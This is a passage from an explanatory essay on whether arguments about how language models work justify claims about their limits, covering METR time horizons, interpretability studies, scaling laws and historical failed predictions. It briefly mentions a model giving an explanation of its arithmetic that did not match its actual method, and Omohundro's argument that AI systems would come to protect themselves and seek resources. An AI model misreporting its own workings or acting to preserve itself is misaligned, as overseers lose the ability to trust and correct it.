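Some people infer a limit from a description of the model instead of from tests, but they usually leave out a step between the description and the limit. The most common description is that a language model "only predicts the next word". They conclude that it can't reason or plan, and they expect this limit to be permanent because every larger model will also predict the next word. A sound argument of this kind would be stronger evidence than any number of failed tests, but it would have to show that predicting the next word rules out reasoning and planning.

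### What "only predicts the next word" leaves open

The phrase is accurate about how a model produces text, but that alone rules out nothing. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is a rule of probability and holds for any source of text. A physicist's letters have next-word probabilities too, and a program that got them exactly right would write letters as good as hers. The amount of calculation a real network can do before each word does limit it, and the proofs about transformers that answer in one pass are about that limit.

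The phrase also accurately describes pretraining, though later training rewards whole answers. Pretraining rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them, so to infer a limit from the training objective, one has to know which procedure the network learned or show that no procedure it could learn would perform the task.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) showed that one objective can produce very different procedures. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised its examples. Much later in training, with the same data and objective, it began to get the unseen sums right too. Nanda's team analysed the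 finished network and found that it treated each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles using trigonometry.

Someone who examined that network early in training could have correctly observed that it was only memorising and still been wrong to conclude that networks trained this way can't learn addition.

Optimists skip the same step when they argue that a network must understand the world to predict text well. A network might get most of its reward from simpler tricks and never learn anything better.

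### Do errors compound?

LeCun made a more precise argument in talks in 2023, using the same arithmetic as the argument about 10,000-token outputs that Lawsen discussed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and n at 100, that is 37%, and it falls further as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind were doomed without a major redesign.

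But with e at 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer falls to 37% only when the answer reaches 1,000 tokens. The formula therefore gives a fixed limit only if something stops e from falling, and the argument includes no reason to expect that.

The formula also assumes that e stays the same throughout an answer, that errors are independent and that no later token can repair one. Allowing repairs makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance per step of recovering. In a long task, its chance of being on track at any given step settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, whether the task takes a thousand steps or a million. Without repairs, its chance of still being on track after a thousand steps would be 0.004%. Reasoning models do go back and correct their work, but some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting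 the only copy of a file.

The best data for testing the formula come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since it is usually several times faster than a person.

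In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's figures fairly well. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict, which Ord thought might be because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

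A curve can fit the averages even if errors aren't independent, and METR's results on individual tasks suggest that they aren't. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had faced the same constant risk of error on every task, it would have got the same result all six times on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks, rather than about two-thirds.

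GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt. Its failures therefore came largely from particular tasks it couldn't do, and much less from slips that could happen on any task. Extra attempts would do little to help with that third.

The assumption of a constant risk per minute has a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Under Ord's constant-risk model, by contrast, a system with a 30-minute horizon would succeed at 95% of the 2-minute tasks and only 50% of the 30-minute ones.

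The error rate has also fallen a long way from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the risk of failure per minute has dropped from about 1.4% to 0.03%.

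The half-life formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one chance in 280 trillion of finishing a 40-hour task. That may be roughly right for that model, but as a forecast for language models in general, it would have been badly wrong within two years.

The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

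METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So a week-long horizon on METR's tasks refutes the claim that compounding errors limit language models to short tasks, but it is a poor guide to how long they can work unsupervised in an office.

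### Chomsky's impossible languages

In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model would be equally good at learning English and languages that no human could acquire, and so could teach us nothing about human language. Chomsky said elsewhere that this property "can't be modified".

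In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) noticed that the critics had cited only one experiment, on an older kind of network. They ran a larger test by altering English text to make languages that people almost certainly couldn't learn. Some languages shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words or four tokens after the verb. Linguists often say that no human grammar uses counting rules like these.

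Kallini and colleagues trained five new copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on each language and measured how well each copy predicted 10,000 sentences that were not in its training data. The copies trained on ordinary English, or something close to it, learned fastest and predicted best. The gap was wide for the random shuffles but very small for the counting rules, so the researchers examined these more closely. The copies trained on the counting rules had learned to predict the marker in the right place, though less strongly than when it came straight after the verb. They were also better at counting tokens than words, which makes sense because a language model's input consists of tokens.

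Kallini and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because words that help predict each other tend to be close together in real languages, and training on next-word prediction favours such patterns. If they are right, the training objective itself gave the model a bias that Chomsky said it couldn't have.

The result counts strongly against the claim that models learn all languages equally well, but it doesn't show that they share human limits, since GPT-2 did learn the counting rules. The study also tested only one network design and altered only English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more ways of altering them. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. Chomsky may turn out to be largely right about GPT-2, but finding out took experiments, and his description of the mechanism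 didn't justify his certainty.

### A weakness predicted from the training

Thomas McCoy and colleagues had more success with a more modest prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they asked what tendencies a system would develop from predicting internet text. They expected it to do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They also expected it to do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. For example, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) appears all over the web, while a similar formula with other numbers hardly appears at all.

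They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the effects they had predicted. One task was decoding a cipher, which GPT-4 did correctly 51% of the time when the sentence was a likely one and 13% when it was unlikely. A year later they repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely, and it wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones.

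The prediction therefore held up in a model with a good deal of extra training. But it covered only which tasks would be harder, and set no limit on how well a model could do them. On the sentences that suited it least, o1 did nearly as well as GPT-4 had on those that suited it best. It would have been wrong to conclude from the original paper that language models can't decode ciphers.

Something similar may be true of tasks that require judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models should improve faster at code and mathematics than at tasks such as choosing a research question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes results that fit this. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than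 people at marking philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

### What researchers have found inside

Researchers can sometimes identify the procedure a trained network follows, which makes the missing step easier to supply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a number of short prompts. One prompt asked it to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began writing the second line, the network contained activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that line would end on. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

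The model planned only one line ahead, but it did so before writing any of that line. This is direct evidence against the claim in *The Novelty Horizon H_N* that language models have no mechanism for planning within a single pass.

The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, so its explanation did not reveal the method it had used. In other models, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that the network represents numbers on a helix and adds them by something like rotation, while Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found what they called a bag of heuristics, many small rules that each work for some range of numbers.

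Findings like these are stronger evidence against a supposed limit than for one. Finding one planning mechanism refutes the claim that there are none. But researchers who don't find a mechanism may have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The methods can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent signs of brain activity. The paper reports that several popular methods for explaining neural networks give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. This can happen even with methods that test cause and effect. A finding deserves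 more trust if the same method finds nothing in a random network, and if changing the supposed mechanism changes the output as the researchers predicted, as it did with the poem.

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would move towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. He wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. The team doesn't yet consider those translations reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and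 colleagues, 2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated ideas together. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of the units he examined have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the whole network can compute, let alone what it could compute after more training.

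### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Researchers know some regularities about these models much better than they know the mechanisms behind them. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average error in predicting text, called the loss, to its size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Increasing N tenfold cuts the middle term by a little over half, and increasing D tenfold cuts the last term by a little under half. Laws like this can predict well. OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

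The constant E, which the DeepMind team put at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It mostly reflects how unpredictable text is, rather than a limit on what models can do. Even a perfect predictor couldn't know which name a novelist will pick for a character. The value is also uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) got 1.82 when they refitted the published data.

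Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws but haven't agreed on one, so nobody can show from the mechanism that the curve must continue or where it must bend. The loss is also an average over all text, so predicting it gives little indication of whether a model will be able to do a particular task.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Small models scored about as well as chance, but beyond some size the scores rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from how answers were scored. For example, a five-digit answer might earn a point only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score then goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Scoring each digit separately would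 show steady progress.

All-or-nothing marking explains many of the sudden jumps in test scores, though perhaps not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother marking. And improvement in individual digits doesn't matter to a person who needs the whole number right. In either case, a model can be close to passing a test while its score is still near zero. Someone who already believes that next-word prediction can't produce arithmetic will take that score as confirmation, even though a smoother measure might have shown the ability developing.

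### When a mechanism does support a limit

The network that adds modulo 113 provides a good example of an argument from mechanism. It has inputs only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it can't add 200 and 5. And since researchers know how it adds, they can be confident that it will keep giving 37 for 100 + 50 instead of 150. They could predict both failures without running a test. But these limits apply to one network, and anybody can train a similar one with more numbers.

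To show that a large language model can't do something because of how it works, an argument has to describe the procedure the trained network actually uses, or else apply to every procedure its design allows, as the proofs about a single pass do. Researchers should also have tested the description by changing parts of the network and checking that its behaviour changed as expected. A description of the training objective isn't enough, because it neither identifies the procedure the network uses nor covers every procedure the design allows.

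For the limit to follow, the task must also require something that the procedure lacks. This is easy to get wrong because there may be more than one way to do the task. Someone who searched Claude 3.5 Haiku for the method of carrying digits, and correctly found that the model didn't use it, might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't add.

Finally, the limit has to hold under every extension the claim covers. Further training can replace a network's procedure, as it did when Nanda's network stopped relying on memorised sums, and working space and tools can supply what a single pass lacks. An argument that meets all the other conditions may therefore justify near certainty about today's model but much less confidence about its successor. The claim that no extension will ever help needs a reason that applies to every procedure further training might produce. For large language models,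 the only reasons that general are proofs, which rest on their own assumptions.

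## Technologies declared impossible or exhausted

People made confident claims about the limits of technology long before AI existed, and we now know how some of those claims turned out. A few were wrong even though the arguments for them were much better than "it only predicts the next word".

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. He set a limit on the Earth's age, not on a technology, but he derived it the way people usually derive limits from physics. He combined a sound law with some assumptions and ruled out everything beyond the answer.

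Kelvin supposed that the Earth began as a ball of uniformly hot rock and cooled from the surface inwards. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. After five minutes the cold has reached about one centimetre into the meat, and after 20 minutes about two, because the time needed grows with the square of the depth. The temperature just under the skin therefore rises steeply with depth at first and more gently later, so anyone who measures the slope can work out how long the turkey has been in there. For the Earth:

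t = T² / (π κ G²)

T is the starting temperature, G is how fast the temperature now rises with depth near the surface, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. With T at 3,900°C, G at 36°C per kilometre and κ at about 37 square metres a year, the age comes to about 100 million years. Allowing for uncertain measurements, Kelvin put it between 24 million and 400 million. He had also calculated that the Sun could have shone for at most 100 million years on the energy released when it formed. Because the two results agreed, he became more confident in both. He later cut his estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years.

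The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic and measurements were fine, since the same calculation with modern values gives 24 million to 96 million years. John Perry, his former assistant, published the real flaw in 1895. Kelvin had assumed a rigid interior, in which heat can move outwards only by conduction. If the interior flows, even very slowly, it keeps carrying heat up to the bottom of a thin solid lid, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for far longer. Perry found that with a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measured gradient fitted any age up to two or three billion years.

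Kelvin knew from the tides that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock which is rigid for a day may still flow over a billion years. In his published reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin instead attacked Perry's idea that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. Perry's argument about flow did not depend on that idea.

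Knowing about radioactivity would have barely changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, although the popular version of the story blames his error on not knowing about it. Radioactivity supplies about half the heat now leaving the Earth, but that heat comes from the whole 2,900-kilometre depth of the mantle. By Kelvin's own calculation, conduction could bring up heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres in 100 million years, which is about 5% of the mantle's volume. His argument about the Sun did fail because he was missing a source of energy, nuclear fusion. The two arguments had seemed to confirm each other, but they failed for unrelated reasons.

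Scientists could find good reason to doubt Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age before radium was discovered. In 1895, Perry accepted Kelvin's mathematics, examined the assumptions behind it, and found the weak one.

### Limits that fell to another route

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never find out what the stars are made of. He reasoned that chemistry needs a sample and we can only look at stars. He was right that we can only look, but in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element gives off and absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so we can learn what a star contains from its light. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew what caused them.

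Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and that method is still hopeless for producing power. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a different method. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard didn't know of an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin found in 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and a team in Chicago had a reactor running by the end of 1942. Rutherford understood very well how his own experiments worked, but he wrongly extended his conclusion to every other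 way of releasing the energy.

Engineers fully understood how optical lithography worked, yet people predicted its end too early several times. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon. The narrowest line they can print is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. Around 1980, typical values were 436 nanometres for λ, 0.28 for NA and 0.8 for k, which give lines about 1,250 nanometres wide. Many engineers expected the method to fail at about 1,000 nanometres and X-rays or electron beams to replace it. It passed that limit and the smaller ones they predicted later. Rebecca Henderson's 1995 history of the industry is subtitled *The unexpectedly long old age of optical lithography*.

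The formula was right, but the forecasters had treated its three adjustable numbers as nearly fixed. Engineers moved to light of 193 nanometres, raised NA to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the chip, and got k down to about 0.28. With those values the formula gives 40 nanometres. They made even finer features by exposing the same layer several times. The newest machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which physicists used to call soft X-rays, so someone who bet on X-rays in 1980 was nearly right.

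### Limits that held, and promises that didn't

The French Academy of Sciences stopped considering designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and none has worked since. As Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, the conservation of energy implies that every such machine will fail, so we don't need to know how a particular one works. Kelvin relied on the same law to estimate the Earth's age, but he also had to assume that the Earth is rigid, is made of the same material throughout, and has no undiscovered source of energy. The case against perpetual motion needs none of these assumptions, since a machine that ran on an undiscovered source of energy wouldn't be a perpetual motion machine.

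Dennard scaling worked for about thirty years and then stopped. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of s and lower its voltage by the same factor. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance times the voltage squared times the switching rate. Capacitance falls by a factor of s, the voltage squared falls by s², and the switching rate can rise by s, so each transistor uses 1/s² as much power. It also takes up 1/s² as much area, so power per unit area stays the same and a faster chip gets no hotter.

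Around 2005 chip makers could no longer lower the voltage, because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. Lowering the switching voltage by a tenth of a volt typically multiplies the leak by about ten. Dennard's group had noted in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale with the rest. In this case knowledge of the mechanism did support a limit, because the leak depends on the chip's temperature, which engineers couldn't change as easily as they changed the wavelength in lithography. But computers kept getting more powerful, because chip makers put more processors on each chip, an arrangement that also suits neural networks.

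Expert systems stalled in the late 1980s. These programs applied if-then rules, sometimes thousands of them, that engineers had written after interviewing specialists. Some were useful for years. But every exception needed another rule, new rules interfered with old ones, and the programs couldn't sensibly handle cases their writers hadn't foreseen. Since people had written every rule, they could see exactly why the systems failed. Companies gave up because the rules cost too much to maintain, not because anyone had proved that a large enough set of rules couldn't work.

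Confident predictions of what AI would soon do have also been wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He understood his own programs thoroughly, but no one understood how people do most of their work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring and training them. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Nobody could explain how the networks read a scan, and he was extrapolating from how fast they were improving. The trend in image recognition didn't show whether machines could do the rest of a radiologist's job, such as carrying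 out procedures and advising other doctors, which a student choosing a career in 2016 also needed to know.

### Why a list of famous mistakes gives no base rate

Comte and Rutherford appear in many collections of foolish predictions. So does the Boeing engineer, quoted by Armstrong and colleagues, who said of a ten-passenger airliner that nobody would ever build a bigger plane. Such collections leave out the predictions that proved right, so they don't show that people who announce limits are usually wrong.

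A collection of failed predictions can't show how often claims about limits are wrong, because its compilers picked them for being wrong. Suppose someone collects every mistaken claim about limits and finds 50. The list would be the same whether people had made 100 such claims altogether, half of them mistaken, or 10,000, with one in 200 mistaken.

Correct claims are also harder to collect. People don't tell stories about engineers who correctly doubted that airliners would ever run on nuclear reactors. And no event can finally confirm a claim that something will never happen, though a single event can refute it. Including perpetual motion and expert systems makes the list more balanced, but it still isn't a representative sample, because somebody chose those examples too. The stories can show how a good argument goes wrong, and so where to look for the weak point in the next one.

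Collections of failed promises have the same fault. *AI Timelines*, a set of pages by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, argues that early dates for human-level AI are more likely to reach the public. It also argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make experts' estimates too early by decades. In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the same group found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys.

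### What happens when someone scores every forecast

A fairer method is to check every forecast in a document. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts judged the whole list and found that about 45% had happened. Direct satellite broadcasts and widespread business computers had arrived, but human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives had not.

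Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. If they had given each item 92%, their average Brier score would have been about 0.47. Giving every item 50% would have produced a better score of 0.25.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 long-range reports on subjects from population to spacecraft. A forecast counted as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time span, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen in seven to thirteen years. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) were correct. Across all subjects, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends were correct, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert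 forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general.

An earlier analysis by Fye and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists mark them. The average was 76%. The marking was more lenient than Mullins's. Near misses got partial credit, and a technology counted if any country had a tested system, even if no one used it. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors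 and networks, averaged 87%, while those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 65%. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right and no other field did better than 50%. He suggested that the steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of these, 34% of the 62 by experts and 39% of the 33 by other people put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

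Armstrong and Sotala then studied five famous predictions in depth with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers included some of the best-informed people in the world on computers, but they were badly wrong to think that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

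Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no particular knowledge of computing, attacked AI research in 1965 in *Alchemy and AI*. He predicted that its early successes would give way to disappointment, and he had the right reasons, including the ambiguity of language and people's reliance on context. But he also suggested that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He understood what the programs of 1965 lacked but didn't foresee that later researchers would find ways to supply much of it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a sensible reader in 1965 would have believed the experts over Dreyfus, and they conclude that it is very hard to tell at the time which forecasters to believe.

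John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 puts no limit on what a computer can do, so it isn't a limit claim in the sense used here. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers would be perfect, but he wouldn't understand a word, and he concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand either. Armstrong and colleagues still drew predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One was that programs made of symbols labelled "red" or "block" would not lead to general intelligence, and researchers largely abandoned that approach. Another was that a project built from brain-like components would have a better chance than one using ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Today's language models run on ordinary digital chips, which counts against Searle's intuition, although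 as neural networks they owe something to the brain.

The other two cases were a set of optimistic predictions and a warning. Nine volunteers rated 172 statements that Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2009, and 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would come to protect themselves and seek resources, almost regardless of their goals. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that this could happen but needed further assumptions to show that it was likely.

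Nearly all these studies score forecasts that something will arrive, so they give little evidence of how often limit claims are wrong. A limit claim is wrong when the technology it ruled out arrives anyway, and Kott and Perconti say they didn't count the technologies their forecasters had missed. Their 81 statements include a few negative ones, for example that laser weapons would not be available and that networks would not have the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti didn't publish a score for each statement, though the one about networks was clearly wrong by 2020.

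They also describe a study in which forecasters in 1981 sorted 18 developments in mental health care into nine that would happen and nine that wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right, but the summary doesn't give separate results for the two groups. Muehlhauser quotes Kahn and Wiener's introduction to a list of ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". The list included antigravity, interstellar travel and large bases on the Moon. None of the ten had happened by 2000, but most of these predictions were easy.

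### One claim, three base rates

Suppose someone claims that no system built on a language model will be able to do the whole of an office manager's job by the end of 2030. A base rate from similar past cases would be a good place to start, but the claim belongs to several classes. It could be grouped with claims that a technology won't arrive by a certain date, with claims about computing, or with claims about human-level AI, since the system would have to match people over a wide range of work.

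| Past forecasts of arrival | How many came true | Starting probability that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of all kinds, in long-range reports | 47 of 128 | 63% |
| Computers and communication, from Kahn and Wiener | about 80% | 20% |
| Human-level AI, for dates that had passed by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 94% |

The last row uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short run of results never produces certainty. This gives 16 failures out of 17, or 94%.

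The claim's starting probability therefore ranges from 20% to 94%, depending on which past predictions we compare it with. None of the figures is quite right. The 63% is too high, because Mullins counted a technology that arrived early as a failed forecast, and an early arrival would refute the claim about office managers. The 20% comes from innovations that two well-informed people had picked as very likely. The 94% treats fifteen predictions as separate trials, but they are closer to one trial, since the absence of human-level AI in 2012 settled them all together. If we count them as a single failure, Laplace's rule gives 67%. The average of 63%, 20% and 67% is 50%, the same probability that someone who knew none of this history might have started with.

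Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For language models, the narrow class would be earlier claims that language models couldn't do something, but the evidence about claims made before 2020 is mostly anecdotal.

Armstrong and colleagues complain that people who group cases together rarely justify the grouping. They suggest asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it is hard to think of a small accident that would have stopped it. The economist Robin Hanson has forecast another economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. His pattern does worse because a different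 climate or less coal could easily have changed those dates.

They also distinguish goals that people can reach by steady work from goals that need a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the latter is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. It is hard to see which comparable problems one could use to estimate when it will be proved.

These tests give some guidance about the office manager. The computing class is a good fit if the job consists of tasks on which AI has been improving steadily, regardless of who is ahead. METR has measured such a trend for software tasks with clear instructions. The class is a poor fit if the job depends on abilities nobody has measured, such as noticing that two colleagues have stopped speaking. Deciding which applies requires examining the job, and the details then matter more than the base rate.

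### Whether past wins over sceptics count

Supporters of neural networks often point out that sceptics have been wrong before. Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, accept that history but deny that it predicts who will be right next time. They argue that the obstacles have changed. Researchers had most of the main ideas by 1986 but lacked data and computing power, which later became plentiful. Many of today's obstacles are partly social. In one car-loan project, for example, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their system should predict.

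Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's famous successes came in areas with clear right answers, such as chess, Go and object recognition. They report that elaborate methods hardly beat a simple statistical formula at predicting what will happen to people, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. There is good reason to expect this to last, because whether someone commits a crime next year depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, and no amount of training data contains them. This would limit any forecaster, human or machine, so sceptics' past mistakes about image recognition don't weaken this argument.

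But the subtitle of Narayanan and Kapoor's post, which ends "the past doesn't predict the future", goes too far. A kind of argument that has failed repeatedly deserves less trust the next time. One such argument is that a language model can't do a task because it only predicts words. Saying that the necessary information isn't in the data is a different argument. Narayanan and Kapoor may also underestimate the importance of AI's success with language. A commenter on their post objected that language is far less "highly circumscribed" than chess. If the commenter is right, success with language is better evidence about other open-ended work than success at chess.

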